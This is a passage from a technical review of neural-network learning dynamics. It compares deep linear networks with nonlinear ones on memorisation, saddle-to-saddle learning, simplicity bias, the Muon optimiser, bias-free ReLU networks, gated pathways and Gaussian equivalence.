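They also report it on MNIST, but the evidence there is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network fitted 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the right ones after one epoch, which is a single update in full-batch training. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so the network had hardly learned the wrong labels. After the second epoch, it fitted 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the right ones.

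The result on modular addition is more robust, and it fits the linear account better than it first appears. If the network receives each of the two numbers as a separate input, every answer occurs once with each value of the first number and once with each value of the second. The input-output correlation matrix over all pairs is therefore uniform and contains no information about the rule. Because there is no strong mode to learn, the linear account gives no reason to expect the network to learn the rule faster than noise.

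Song and Ye (2026), *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that whether a model generalises or memorises first depends on its size. They trained small Transformers on modular division. For each size, they measured the number of epochs needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen examples (the time to generalise) and the number needed to fit random labels containing the same amount of information (the time to memorise). Smaller models generalised first, while larger ones memorised first and generalised later, a pattern known as grokking. The size at which the two times were equal predicted fairly well where consistent grokking began, though with a systematic offset.

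Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the information in the random labels divided by the model's estimated storage capacity. It was about 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, or 37 epochs when the labels take up a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they take up half. Because larger models have more capacity, they memorise the same dataset much sooner. A two-layer linear network that starts from small weights doesn't speed up in this way, because its width hardly changes how quickly its modes grow.

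### Diffusion models and the size of the dataset

The largest separation between learning and memorising appears in diffusion models. These models generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step, which they learn to do by predicting the noise added to training images. A model that perfectly minimised its training error could only reproduce its training images.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained image networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. The quality of the generated images stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies of training images appeared only after about 300 steps per image in the dataset. With about 330 images, copying would therefore start just as quality stops improving, while with 10,000 images it would start after about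 30 times as many steps. The time before copying also grew linearly with dataset size when every update used the full dataset, so the delay is not just due to how often the network sees each image. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that Favero and colleagues found the same growth independently.

In the deep linear model, more examples also widen the window between learning the signal and learning the noise, but more slowly. The signal grows relative to the noise only as the square root of the number of examples, so the window, as a multiple of the time needed to learn the signal, grows at roughly that rate.

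The mechanism in diffusion models also seems to be closer to the kernel account. Bonnaire and colleagues reproduced the two time scales in a network whose first layer stays fixed, so the kind of depth that matters in Lampinen and Ganguli's theory plays no part. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) then traced both time scales to the Gram matrix. If the network is trained on n images with d pixels and m noisy copies of each, the Gram matrix has a group of large eigenvalues of order nm/d, which correspond to the general features of the images, and a group of small ones of order m, which correspond to the noise specific to each copy. The network learns an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ in a time of order nm/(dλ). This time is of constant order for the first group and of order n/d for the second, which explains why the second time scale grows linearly with n.

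They derived this for the lazy regime, but the two groups also appeared in a network of ordinary width whose features changed during training. To check that the second group causes the copying, Urfin and colleagues added a penalty that suppressed the small eigenvalues. The network then produced no copies over 10,000 steps, while about half of its images were copies without the penalty. However, this group exists only because each image appears with several samples of noise. It is absent from ordinary supervised learning, so diffusion models are a poor guide to the timing in classifiers.

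Language models do not seem to generalise and memorise in separate phases. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that most of the mechanisms for memorising training text form early, in parallel with generalisation, and that later training mainly refines and maintains existing memories. It leaves open whether this holds for other kinds of memorisation, such as fitting wrong labels.

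### What a linear network cannot memorise

A linear network can fit arbitrary outputs only if there are no more training examples than input dimensions. For each output, a linear map has one adjustable number per input dimension, and every example adds an equation that those numbers must satisfy. With white inputs and D times as many examples as dimensions, the best linear map accounts for about 1/D of the variance of random outputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so a linear network could account for about 6% of the variance of random outputs on that set.

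Adding layers or hidden units to a linear network doesn't increase its capacity to memorise, because with ten outputs the product of the weight matrices still has only 30,720 entries. Zhang and colleagues showed that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on n examples in d dimensions with 2n + d weights, which comes to 103,072 here. Adding weights to a nonlinear network therefore lets it memorise more.

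The two kinds of network also store noise differently. When a linear network fits noise, it changes its response along whole input directions, which affects nearly every new input. In the running example, training to the end raises the test error from 0.17 to 5.6. Du and colleagues' addition model memorised the wrong answers in its training data almost perfectly and still answered nearly all new sums correctly. This is possible because a nonlinear network can change its output near one training example and leave it almost unchanged elsewhere.

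*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes such local changes in a solvable model of diffusion training in the lazy regime. The network first learns a shrunken version of the data's main directions. Later it drives the training error to zero with narrow bumps around the training points. These bumps have no effect on typical new inputs, but predictions on those inputs are poor by then because the network treats everything away from the bumps as pure noise. It starts to reproduce the training examples only much later, after a time that grows faster than any power of the input dimension. Overfitting and memorising individual examples are separate stages in this model. A deep linear network can overfit, but it has no counterpart to the bumps or to the final stage.

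## The order in which nonlinear networks learn

A deep linear network that starts from small weights learns the modes of its data one at a time, strongest first. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that, as the starting strength ε shrinks towards zero, a network with two weight layers learns a mode of strength ŝ at time 1/(2ŝ), measured in units of ln(1/ε). It therefore learns modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 at 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the network has learned only the two strongest modes, and this partial solution is a saddle point of the error. Theorists call this process saddle-to-saddle learning because training moves from near one saddle to near the next, and the error plateaus near each.

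A nonlinear network has no fixed list of modes, so the idea that a network learns its strongest modes first needs a broader definition. The usual one is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to learn simple functions before complex ones. Tests of simplicity bias differ mainly in their definition of "simple".

### Narrow solutions inside wide networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham call a function simple if the architecture can compute it with few units. A unit is one hidden neuron, one convolutional kernel (a small filter that the network slides across its input) or one attention head. They explain in three steps why training adds units gradually.

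The first step is to show that a wide network contains the solutions of narrower ones. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has been trained until its gradient is zero, and the unit's output weight is 2. A network with two units computes the same function if both units have the original unit's input weights and their output weights are 0.5 and 1.5. Each output weight has the same gradient as the original output weight, which is zero. The gradient for each copy's input weights is the original gradient multiplied by that copy's share of the output weight, so it is also zero. The wider network is therefore also at a point where the error surface is flat, although it could fit the data better. The construction works for any activation function and any number of units.

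Some activation functions allow more ways to add a unit without changing what the network computes. If a unit outputs zero when its input weights are zero, the extra unit can be silent. With ReLU, it can be a rescaled copy of another unit, and in a linear network it can be any mixture of the others. In the paper's simulations, the saddles that training visited contained silent, rescaled or mixed units, but never plain copies with the same input weights. Flat points with these extra units are always saddles in linear networks. In other architectures, they are saddles under mild conditions but may otherwise be local minima, where training would get stuck.

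The second step concerns the paths between these points. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical under gradient flow. Similarly, silent units stay silent, ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional, and linear units whose weights are linear combinations of other units' weights remain so. Each of these constraints defines an invariant manifold, a set of weights that training can't leave once inside it. A network on one of these manifolds behaves as if it had fewer units.

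The third step combines the first two. When the network is at a saddle where it effectively uses one unit, a small push that breaks just one of these constraints moves it onto the manifold with two effective units. Gradient flow then keeps it on that manifold until it reaches the next flat point. If two units cannot fit the data, this point is usually another saddle, and the process repeats.

The measure of complexity depends on the architecture. In a linear network, each extra effective unit adds one to the rank of the map, so adding units one by one means learning one mode at a time. The output of a ReLU unit with a single input is flat on one side of a threshold and sloping on the other, so each added unit adds one kink to the network's function. Convolutional networks gain kernels and attention layers gain heads. This generalises the linear result, but it replaces the strength of a mode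 with the number of units, and a function that is simple in this sense need not be the one most strongly present in the data.

### Two causes of plateaus

These steps show that staged paths exist, but training follows them only if something pushes the weights close to a manifold as they leave a saddle. Zhang, Saxe and Latham find two mechanisms that do this, which they analyse in networks with a single layer of units.

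One mechanism depends on the data and operates when a unit's output is linear in its input weights. All the units then grow fastest along the strongest direction of the input-output correlation matrix. Suppose the weights start at size w and the two largest singular values are ŝ₁ and ŝ₂. By the time the weights along the strongest direction have reached ordinary size, those along the next direction are still only about

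w^(1 − ŝ₂/ŝ₁).

With w = 0.001, this is 0.03 for strengths 4 and 2, and 0.18 for strengths 4 and 3. The weights are then close to rank one, so the network is close to the manifold with one effective unit. The stages separate less clearly when the two strengths are closer.

The other mechanism depends on the starting weights and operates when a unit's output is quadratic in its input weights, as in linear self-attention. In the earlier example of two heads, the head that starts ahead reaches ordinary size while the other is still tiny. The network is again close to a manifold with one effective unit, this time because of a random difference between the heads' starting weights.

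The two mechanisms explain why equal singular values remove the later plateaus of a linear network but only shorten those of linear self-attention. When the singular values are equal, the exponent in the formula above is zero, so all directions reach ordinary size together and the linear network goes from rank zero to full rank in a single step. Attention heads still learn in turn because they start from different weights. A plateau in an attention layer's training curve is therefore weaker evidence about the structure of the data than a plateau in a linear network's.

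Plateaus are also an imperfect sign of ordered learning. When Zhang, Saxe and Latham increased the scale of the random starting weights, the plateaus shortened. At intermediate scales they were hard to see, although the network still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. They also started a linear network from large weights of low rank, which are close to a manifold but far from any saddle. The error dropped quickly at first, with no plateau, and then went through stages.

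Their proofs about flat points and manifolds cover deep networks and many activation functions. Their analysis of how weights leave a saddle is partly heuristic and covers only the linear and quadratic cases. For ReLU networks, the evidence that training takes these paths comes from simulations. For deeper networks, they conjecture that whether a layer's output is linear or quadratic in its own weights still predicts which mechanism operates.

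### Why tanh networks start like linear ones

The tanh function is nearly linear close to zero. It turns 0.1 into 0.0997, but 1 into 0.76. A tanh network with small starting weights therefore learns at first by almost the same equations as a linear network. Its units line up with the strongest direction of the input-output correlation matrix, so its first weight matrix becomes approximately rank one.

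In a linear network, rank-one weights lie on an invariant manifold, so training continues to the saddle with one effective unit. ReLU units with proportional weights are also equivalent to one unit, but two tanh units are not. If one tanh unit has twice the input weights of the other, their outputs for the same input might be tanh(1) = 0.76 and tanh(2) = 0.96, which are not in the ratio 1 to 2. No single unit can replace the pair for every input, and their gradients don't keep their weights proportional. Once the weights are large enough for the curvature of tanh to matter, the network is no longer restricted to functions that one unit could compute.

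Zhang, Saxe and Latham conclude that tanh networks probably do not learn from saddle to saddle in general. In their simulations, a network with the activation z·tanh(z), which is close to z² near zero, did go through stages, following the quadratic mechanism. An activation function's behaviour near zero thus determines how learning starts, but its shape further out also affects whether the stages continue. The linear model can therefore correctly predict the start of training in a tanh network but mispredict the rest.

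### What is proved about deep nonlinear networks

For deep networks with smooth activations, Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved how long the first plateau lasts. Their activations are zero at zero and have a positive slope there, as tanh, GELU and SiLU do. The network has one output and learns by gradient flow on squared error. Its first r weight layers start at a small scale ε, and the remaining layers start at ordinary scale. Up to a constant factor, the time needed to leave the saddle is

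- 1/Γ when r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ when r = 2,
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ when r is 3 or more.

Γ is the length of the vector obtained by averaging output times input over the data. With one output, the input-output correlation matrix has only one mode, and Γ is its strength, except that Γ uses an average where the matrix uses a sum. The plateau's length depends on ε as it does in deep linear networks, but with the number of layers that start small in place of total depth. If four layers start small, halving ε makes the plateau about four times longer, whether the network has four layers or twenty.

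The proof extends the balance law of linear networks, which keeps the difference between the sizes of neighbouring layers fixed. With an activation function σ, this difference can drift at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a hidden unit. This quantity is zero for a linear function and about −2z³/3 for tanh, or −0.0007 at z = 0.1. The layers therefore stay almost balanced near the saddle, where z is small, and the calculation reduces to the growth of one signal.

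Rawal and DeWeese also tested the law on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They calculated Γ directly from the training data, set the unknown constant using a single MNIST run, and predicted the escape times for other targets, other starting scales and the other dataset. The predictions were close, including when the targets were the class labels. They also held for both ordinary gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each update from a small random batch of examples.

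The theory also predicts that, if the teacher has several nonlinear features, the network leaves the saddle once and its overlaps with all the features grow together. With white inputs and two perpendicular features of strength 3 and 1, the overlaps grow in a ratio of 3 to 1 from early on. A linear network with one output behaves in the same way, because its correlation matrix has only one mode, so this result is not a departure from the linear theory. Linear networks need several outputs to learn in separate stages, and Rawal and DeWeese leave open whether several outputs would produce such stages in nonlinear networks.

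The theory also requires Γ to be greater than zero, which excludes tasks such as parity, where no single input is correlated with the output. It covers training only up to the end of the first escape, when the network has learned part of the linear component of the task, so it does not describe how or when the network learns the nonlinear remainder.

ReLU needs a different method because its kink at zero means it has no linear approximation there. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, used the fact that multiplying every weight of an L-layer ReLU network by a positive number k multiplies its output by k^L. Near the origin, this lets them separate the direction of the weights from their overall size. The direction settles while the weights are still tiny, and the size then grows rapidly along it. They call this an escape direction, and each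 one has a speed.

Their main theorem is about the fastest one. In layer ℓ, the share of the total squared singular values that lies outside the strongest mode is at most

8c / (√ℓ − c),

where c depends on the data and the speed. Deeper layers are therefore closer to rank one, and the paper proves that they are also closer to linear. But the constants are large. Even if c is 1, the bound drops below 100% only beyond layer 81, so it gives no information about networks of modest depth. For these, the evidence is a six-layer network that the researchers trained on MNIST. After the first plateau, each weight matrix had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second one appeared towards the end of training.

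A small example in the paper shows that the first layers can behave differently. Eight points are spaced evenly around a circle, and neighbouring points have opposite targets, +1 and −1. A ReLU network with rank-one weights can compute only what a single unit computes. If that unit points at one of the eight points, it outputs 1 there and 0.71 at each of the two neighbours. The neighbours' targets have the opposite sign, so the net signal is 1.41 − 1 and the speed is 0.41. A three-layer network whose first weight matrix has rank two can respond to two opposite points and no others, and its speed is 0.5. In experiments, wider networks were more likely to find the faster solution. In a linear network, by contrast, all layers are rank one during the first escape if the strongest singular value of the data is distinct.

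Much of the rest of the picture for ReLU networks is conjecture. Bantzis and colleagues expect wide networks to find the fastest escape direction, although finding it is computationally hard in the worst case even for shallow networks. They also expect the deeper layers to stay close to rank one until the next saddle, and they propose that each later escape raises the network's bottleneck rank. This rank is the smallest number of values that the network could pass through a middle layer and still compute its function. Raising it at each escape would be the ReLU version of learning one mode at a time.

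Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied training after the first escape in a related class of deep networks, whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of *c* when all the weights are multiplied by *c*. They looked at saddles where all the incoming and outgoing weights of some hidden units are zero. They proved that a network starting close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the weights of those inactive units stay small and settle on a direction. In their experiments, the network then moved to another saddle of the same kind, with some units still inactive. They used this pattern to design an algorithm that trains a network with one neuron per layer, adds a neuron and trains again. They consider it an open problem to prove that deeper networks learn from saddle to saddle throughout training.

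### What networks learn first on real data

Researchers have tested simplicity bias in experiments that compare a network with simpler models as it trains. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) compares the network with a linear classifier. Equal accuracy would be weak evidence that the two had learned the same thing, because on a two-class task, two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time agree on only 68% of examples if their errors are independent. The paper therefore measures how much of the network's information about the labels the linear classifier accounts for.

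It defines the first phase of training as the steps before the network performs as well as the linear classifier. At the end of this phase, the linear classifier accounted for almost all of the network's performance, and the network was about as good as the best linear classifier. A nonlinear network could instead have learned a mixture of linear and nonlinear patterns from the beginning. After the first phase, the network learned more complex functions while retaining what it had already learned.

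The result agrees with the theory of small starting weights, in which a smooth network first learns the linear part of its task. This linear-first learning differs from strongest-first learning in deep linear networks, where every function is linear and the ordering is among linear components. One would expect linear-first learning if the deep linear model described the beginning of training and then gradually became less accurate.

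Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, looked for a similar learning order in language models. They measured complexity by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model must consider together. Counting how often pairs of words occur together captures interactions of order two, while a pattern visible only when three words are considered at once is of order three.

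Estimating high-order statistics directly would take far too much text, so researchers built approximate copies of a dataset of simple stories. They used a simplified transformer in which n layers can capture interactions among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so the limits for two, four and six layers are 3, 9 and 33. They trained these models on the stories and used them to rewrite test stories, which produced copies containing interactions only up to the chosen order. The order-3 copies read like broken English. The researchers then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories, and measured its error on each copy during training. When the error on the order-3 copy stops falling, the model has probably learned most of what that copy contains.

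| Copy of the stories | When the model's error stopped improving much |
|---|---|
| Interactions of up to 3 tokens | after about 10,000 steps |
| Interactions of up to 9 tokens | after about 30,000 steps |
| Interactions of up to 33 tokens | still falling at 100,000 steps |

A two-layer model trained to predict the next word showed the same order. Its error on copies with low-order structure levelled off within 500 steps, while its error on the higher-order copies kept falling. Its overall training curve fell smoothly without plateaus, so language models, too, can learn in order without visible stages. Rende and colleagues also cite a finding by Belrose and co-workers that the Pythia language models learn the frequencies of single tokens first, then those of token pairs.

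Rende and colleagues saw these stages when they trained a three-layer model on artificial data with interactions of exactly four tokens. The model's error stayed for a while at the lowest value possible using only pairs of tokens, then at the lowest value possible using triples, and then fell further. The layers also began to change one at a time, starting with the last.

This is good evidence for simplicity bias in transformers, but it has limits. The copies are only as accurate as the models and sampling method that produced them, and Rende and colleagues cannot rule out leftover correlations from the sampling. The experiments also did not vary an interaction's strength separately from its order. In the linear model, a mode is learned early because it is strong. If low-order statistics are also the strongest in natural text, the experiments cannot show whether order or strength determines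 when a transformer learns them.

### How the optimiser changes the order

The theory so far assumes gradient descent, in which stronger components of the data produce larger gradients. Muon, an optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, removes much of this difference. At each step it keeps the singular vectors of a weight matrix's gradient and sets all the non-zero singular values to approximately 1. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed an idealised version that sets them to exactly 1 and has no momentum (the usual averaging over past gradients).

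The effect on a two-layer linear network is easy to derive. With balanced layers and aligned starting weights, each layer has strength a in a given mode, and gradient flow changes a at a rate proportional to a(ŝ − a²). Idealised Muon replaces this rate with a constant until a² reaches ŝ. If the constant is 1, the mode's strength is

s(t) = (√ε + t)²  until s = ŝ.

Under Muon, all the modes have the same strength at first, and each stops growing when it reaches its target strength ŝ, at a time of about √ŝ. Modes with targets of 4, 2 and 1 stop at about 2, 1.4 and 1, so the weakest finishes first. Dragutinović and colleagues credit this result to Vasudeva and co-workers, and they point out that Muon is faster because it avoids the saddles where gradient descent slows down.

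The change would be costly in the noisy teacher-student model. Take the earlier example with 100 inputs, 50 outputs, a student of width 50 and one teacher mode of strength 3. Under idealised Muon, the 49 noise modes grow exactly as fast as the teacher's mode. If x is their common strength early in training, the test error is

(50x² − 5.51x + 9) / 9,

which is lowest at x = 0.055, where it is 0.98. No later stopping time does better. Early stopping with gradient flow gives 0.167. The difference comes entirely from the order of learning, since both methods start from the same weights and end with the same fit to the training data.

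Dragutinović and colleagues then looked for the same change in nonlinear networks. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with an extra bright pixel whose position revealed the label. To measure whether the network relied on the digit or the pixel, they used images in which the two indicated different labels. The network began to use both early on with Muon, but relied on the digit alone for much longer with SGD. For both optimisers, the measured curves had a similar shape to curves derived from the linear theory, in which one singular value represented each feature. The test was qualitative, because the researchers chose the strengths of the two features to represent the data rather than calculating them from it.

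In linear self-attention, gradient flow from small, aligned weights provably learns one head at a time, while idealised Muon trains all the heads at once. In this task, the network has to produce the value 1/λ along an input direction of variance λ, as a product of three weights. Muon increases each weight at a constant rate, so the time needed is proportional to λ^(−1/3). A direction with variance 1 therefore takes twice as long to learn as one with variance 8, a much smaller gap than under gradient flow from small weights.

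Losing the order also affected generalisation. A small transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it handled steps of −2, which it had never seen, almost as well as steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it handled them badly. The Muon network's two heads contributed about equally, whereas the SGD network relied more on one of its heads. SGD did not always generalise better. In the MNIST experiment, it did better than Muon on plain digits when the extra pixel was faint but worse when the pixel was bright, because SGD learns a strong feature first even if it is misleading.

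Noise in the gradients can restore the order. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that Muon learns the modes of a low-rank matrix in parallel when every update uses all the data, but one after another when the batches are small. A one-dimensional analogy is an optimiser that uses only the sign of the gradient. Without noise, gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 both give an update of 1. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the gradient at each step makes the average updates 0.08 and 0.16. These are again proportional to the gradient, so a stronger mode grows faster.

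The two papers do not directly conflict. Dragutinović and colleagues used batches in their convolutional experiment and still saw Muon learn both features together, presumably because the batch noise was too weak to restore the order. Neither paper shows whether the batches used to train large language models are small enough to restore it.

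## Conditions under which a nonlinear network behaves like a linear one

Most of the agreement between linear and nonlinear networks described so far was observed in experiments or holds only at the start of training. For example, tanh networks with small weights follow nearly linear equations at first. In a few settings, researchers have derived the agreement from the training equations.

### ReLU networks without bias terms

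In most networks, each hidden unit adds an adjustable constant, called a bias term, to its weighted inputs before it applies the activation function. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, studied ReLU networks that lack these constants. Their argument starts from the identity

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

For z = 3 the two halves add up to 3, and for z = −3 they cancel. A network with one hidden layer, input weights w_h and output weights b_h therefore computes

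f(x) = ½ Σ b_h (w_h·x) + ½ Σ b_h |w_h·x|.

The first sum is linear and therefore odd, which means that reversing the sign of x reverses the sign of the sum. The second sum is even, which means that x and −x give the same value. An odd function has no even part, so if the network computes an odd function, the second sum is zero for every x and the function is linear.

The argument about training needs symmetric data, meaning that for every training input x with target y, the data also contain −x with target −y. With unlimited data, zero-mean Gaussian inputs and any odd target function meet this condition. Both members of a pair contribute the same amount to the input-output correlation matrix, because (−y)(−x) = yx. For example, an input of 3 with target 6 contributes 18, and so does −3 with target −6. A linear unit learns from both examples and receives 36 in total, while a ReLU unit learns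 only from the one that switches it on and receives 18. Whichever way its weights point, the ReLU unit is on for one member of each pair, so its gradient is half that of the linear unit.

This reasoning works only while the network's output is odd, which requires the second sum to stay at zero. Small random starting weights nearly ensure this. Early in training, the units line up with the input-output correlation, so each w_h is close to b_h times a common direction r. The second sum is then |r·x|/2 times the difference between the total squared output weight of the units with positive b_h and that of the units with negative b_h. In a wide network with zero-mean random weights, these totals are almost equal. From then on, all the output weights grow by the same factor, so the totals stay almost equal and the network stays nearly linear.

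The ReLU network therefore follows the linear network's path at half the speed, with weights √2 times as large. It half-learns a component of strength 4 at 2.07τ, compared with 1.04τ for the two-layer linear network. A network with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by c, learns at (1 + c)/2 times the linear speed, or 55% for c = 0.1.

The theorem covers networks with one output and assumes that the alignment and the equal totals are exact at the start. In simulations that started from small random weights, which meet neither assumption exactly, the trained weights stayed within 0.3% of the prediction. The proof also covers weight decay and logistic loss. *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks* (Hajjar and Chizat, 2022) gives a similar result for infinitely wide networks that learn from the whole input distribution instead of a finite sample. These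 networks train as linear predictors if the target function is odd.

The equivalence is a disadvantage when the odd target is nonlinear, because the network learns only the best linear fit. Lyu and colleagues (2021) studied a form of data augmentation that adds (−x, −y) for every example (x, y). Zhang and colleagues warn that this augmentation can therefore prevent a ReLU network from learning a nonlinear task that it might have learned from the original data.

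### When the symmetry is not exact

No real dataset is exactly symmetric. In a test with six data points, Zhang and colleagues moved one point a distance δ from its symmetric position. The ReLU network's loss first followed the linear network's curve, then plateaued while the solution stayed nearly linear. Finally, the network learned a nonlinear solution. The length of the plateau was roughly proportional to 1/δ. The final decision boundaries ran close to the training points, which suggests that small changes to the inputs could change the network's predictions.

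Noise in the targets also breaks the symmetry. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, considered a linear target with independent noise on each example. Above a certain number of training examples, the network converges to the ordinary least-squares line instead of fitting every noisy target. The noise averages out as examples accumulate, so the data become more symmetric.

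Lampinen and Ganguli's perpendicular inputs contain no mirrored pairs, so the half-speed theorem doesn't cover their leaky ReLU simulations. A ReLU unit on such data learns from a random half of the examples and picks up the sampling noise described earlier. But Zhang and colleagues found that a ReLU network with a single output still evolves on such data like two independent linear networks, one trained on the examples with positive labels and the other on those with negative labels.

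Suppose there are 100 perpendicular inputs of length one, half labelled +1 and half −1. One linear network trained on all of them has a single mode of strength √100 = 10. If two separate linear networks are trained instead, one for each label, each has a mode of strength √50 ≈ 7.1 and takes about 1.4 times as long to learn it. This predicts how fast the ReLU network fits its training data, but the function it learns is not linear, because its two groups of units switch on for different inputs. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) calls the assumption of perpendicular inputs restrictive but useful as a test bed, and notes that it can sometimes be relaxed to random high-dimensional data.

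Depth weakens the equivalence. A ReLU network with three weight layers and no bias terms can compute some odd nonlinear functions, and deep networks trained on symmetric data learn nonlinear solutions when the target is nonlinear. When the target was linear, though, Zhang and colleagues observed a pattern close to that of a deep linear network. The first and last weight matrices had rank one, as in the linear network, while the middle ones had rank two, with zeros where the linear network had negative weights.

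This pattern splits the hidden units into two groups, one active when r·x is positive and the other when it is negative. The values passed between the middle layers are all nonnegative, so every ReLU after the first has no effect, and the two groups together compute a linear function. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network that reaches this pattern keeps it and then learns like a deep linear network, apart from constant factors. It is still a conjecture that training from small random weights reaches the pattern.

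### Gated networks and competing pathways

A ReLU network can also train like several linear networks when the task is nonlinear. In the XOR task, the inputs are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the target is −1 if the two entries have the same sign and +1 if they differ. The sum of target times input over the four examples is zero, so a linear network cannot learn the task. Zhang and colleagues found that a ReLU network's loss curve on a task of this kind overlaps with those of four linear networks, each trained on one example.

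Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, developed a general theory of such cases. A ReLU unit multiplies its input z by a gate, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The gate depends on the unit's weights, so it can change during training. In a gated deep linear network, the researcher instead decides in advance which units or connections are open for each input. *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (2019) had already introduced a model that separates the gate from the weights. That paper does not claim that its model and a ReLU network train equivalently, since a ReLU unit uses the same weights to compute z and to set the gate.

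A pathway is a chain of weight matrices from input to output. Let g_p be 1 for inputs that open every gate along pathway p, and 0 otherwise. The gates then enter the training equations only through two kinds of average over the data:

- the input-output correlation of each pathway, the average of g_p y xᵀ;
- the input correlation of each pair of pathways, the average of g_p g_q x xᵀ.

Apart from its gates, a gated deep linear network is the same as a deep linear network, so each pathway trains as a linear network on the examples that open it. Pathways that are open for the same example share its remaining error. If all the pathways' correlation matrices have the same singular vectors, and the weights start aligned with them, the modes separate and each follows a one-dimensional equation. In the XOR task, the correlation over the whole dataset is zero, but four pathways that each open for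 one example have non-zero correlations. The solution for this gated network closely matched simulations of a ReLU network with 128 hidden units.

A weight matrix learns faster when the data on its pathways have strong modes and when many pathways use it. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a race in which the fastest pathways reduce the error first and leave little for the others to learn. One of their tasks has 100 routes, connecting ten input domains to ten output domains. At equal weights, a hidden layer shared by all the routes grows 100 times as fast as one reserved for a single route. Networks that started from small weights therefore learned a shared representation. On rotated and permuted versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they performed almost perfectly on untrained routes once training covered about 40% of the routes. Networks that started from large weights learned the trained routes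 just as well but failed on the untrained ones.

The theory does not include a rule for choosing the gates. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, looked for the fewest gating patterns that reproduce a given ReLU network's training. Copying the on-off pattern of every unit always works, but the resulting gated network has as many pathways as the ReLU network has units, so it is no easier to understand.

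Their first task adds a third input to XOR, equal to Δ when the target is +1 and −Δ when it is −1. If Δ is positive, a linear boundary can separate the two classes. One gated network has two pathways, one for each class. Adding up the two positive examples gives

(1, −1, Δ) + (−1, 1, Δ) = (0, 0, 2Δ),

which has length 2Δ. Another gated network has four pathways, one for each example, and each example has length √(2 + Δ²). Since stronger correlations give faster learning, the second network wins when √(2 + Δ²) is greater than 2Δ, which means Δ below √(2/3), or about 0.82. In simulations, ReLU networks followed whichever of the two gated networks was faster. They switched to a nonlinear boundary well before the task required one.

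Stronger modes are therefore still learned first in this setting, but a mode's strength is measured within a subset of the examples, and the race determines which subsets matter. In a deep linear network, the only subset is the whole dataset.

Jarvis and colleagues also trained networks to list the properties of objects in three contexts, where some properties depend on the context. A gated network with four pathways reproduced the ReLU network's training. One pathway was open for every example, and each of the others was open in two of the three contexts. Their proof that this gating is unique, apart from trivial rearrangements, relies on simulations to rule out the last alternative. With a second hidden layer, the match was less exact. The loss curves varied over 100 runs because the weights aligned with the data at different times, but the gated network reproduced the typical curve and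 the amount of variation. The method is useful only when a few pathways are enough, and finding them is still difficult, although a simple clustering procedure recovered them in the three-context task.

Gates also change how test error depends on width. *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks* (Li and Sompolinsky, 2022) analysed Bayesian networks whose hidden units all share the same fixed gates. With many gates, these networks behave much like ReLU networks. In a purely linear Bayesian network, width affects only the spread of the predictions, but with gates it also affects their average. Wider networks did better when the teacher used all parts of the input equally, but narrower ones did better when it relied mainly on one part, because at finite width training strengthens the gates that matter for the task. Simulations with gradient descent showed the same trends.

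### Many input dimensions and few examples

The next equivalence concerns test error instead of the course of training. In a random-feature network, the hidden weights keep their random starting values and only the output weights learn. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that when such a network is large, one can replace each hidden unit's output σ(w·x) with

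μ₀ + μ₁(w·x) + μ₂ × (independent Gaussian noise)

without changing the training or test error. The three constants depend only on the activation function σ. This result is known as Gaussian equivalence.

For ReLU, the constants follow from the identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. If z is standard Gaussian, |z|/2 has mean μ₀ = 0.40 and standard deviation μ₂ = 0.30. It is uncorrelated with z, so μ₁ = 0.5 and the linear part accounts for 73% of the unit's variance. The absolute values cancelled across units on symmetric data, but they act as noise in a random-feature network.

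The nonlinear terms can act as noise because there are too few examples to reveal their structure. A general quadratic function of 200 inputs has 20,100 coefficients, too many for 600 examples to determine. Nguyen and Barbier made the same point about the best possible predictor. In Hu and Lu's simulations with 200 inputs and 600 examples, the ReLU network and its linear replacement already had nearly equal errors.

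The proof has several conditions:

- The inputs are Gaussian and uncorrelated.
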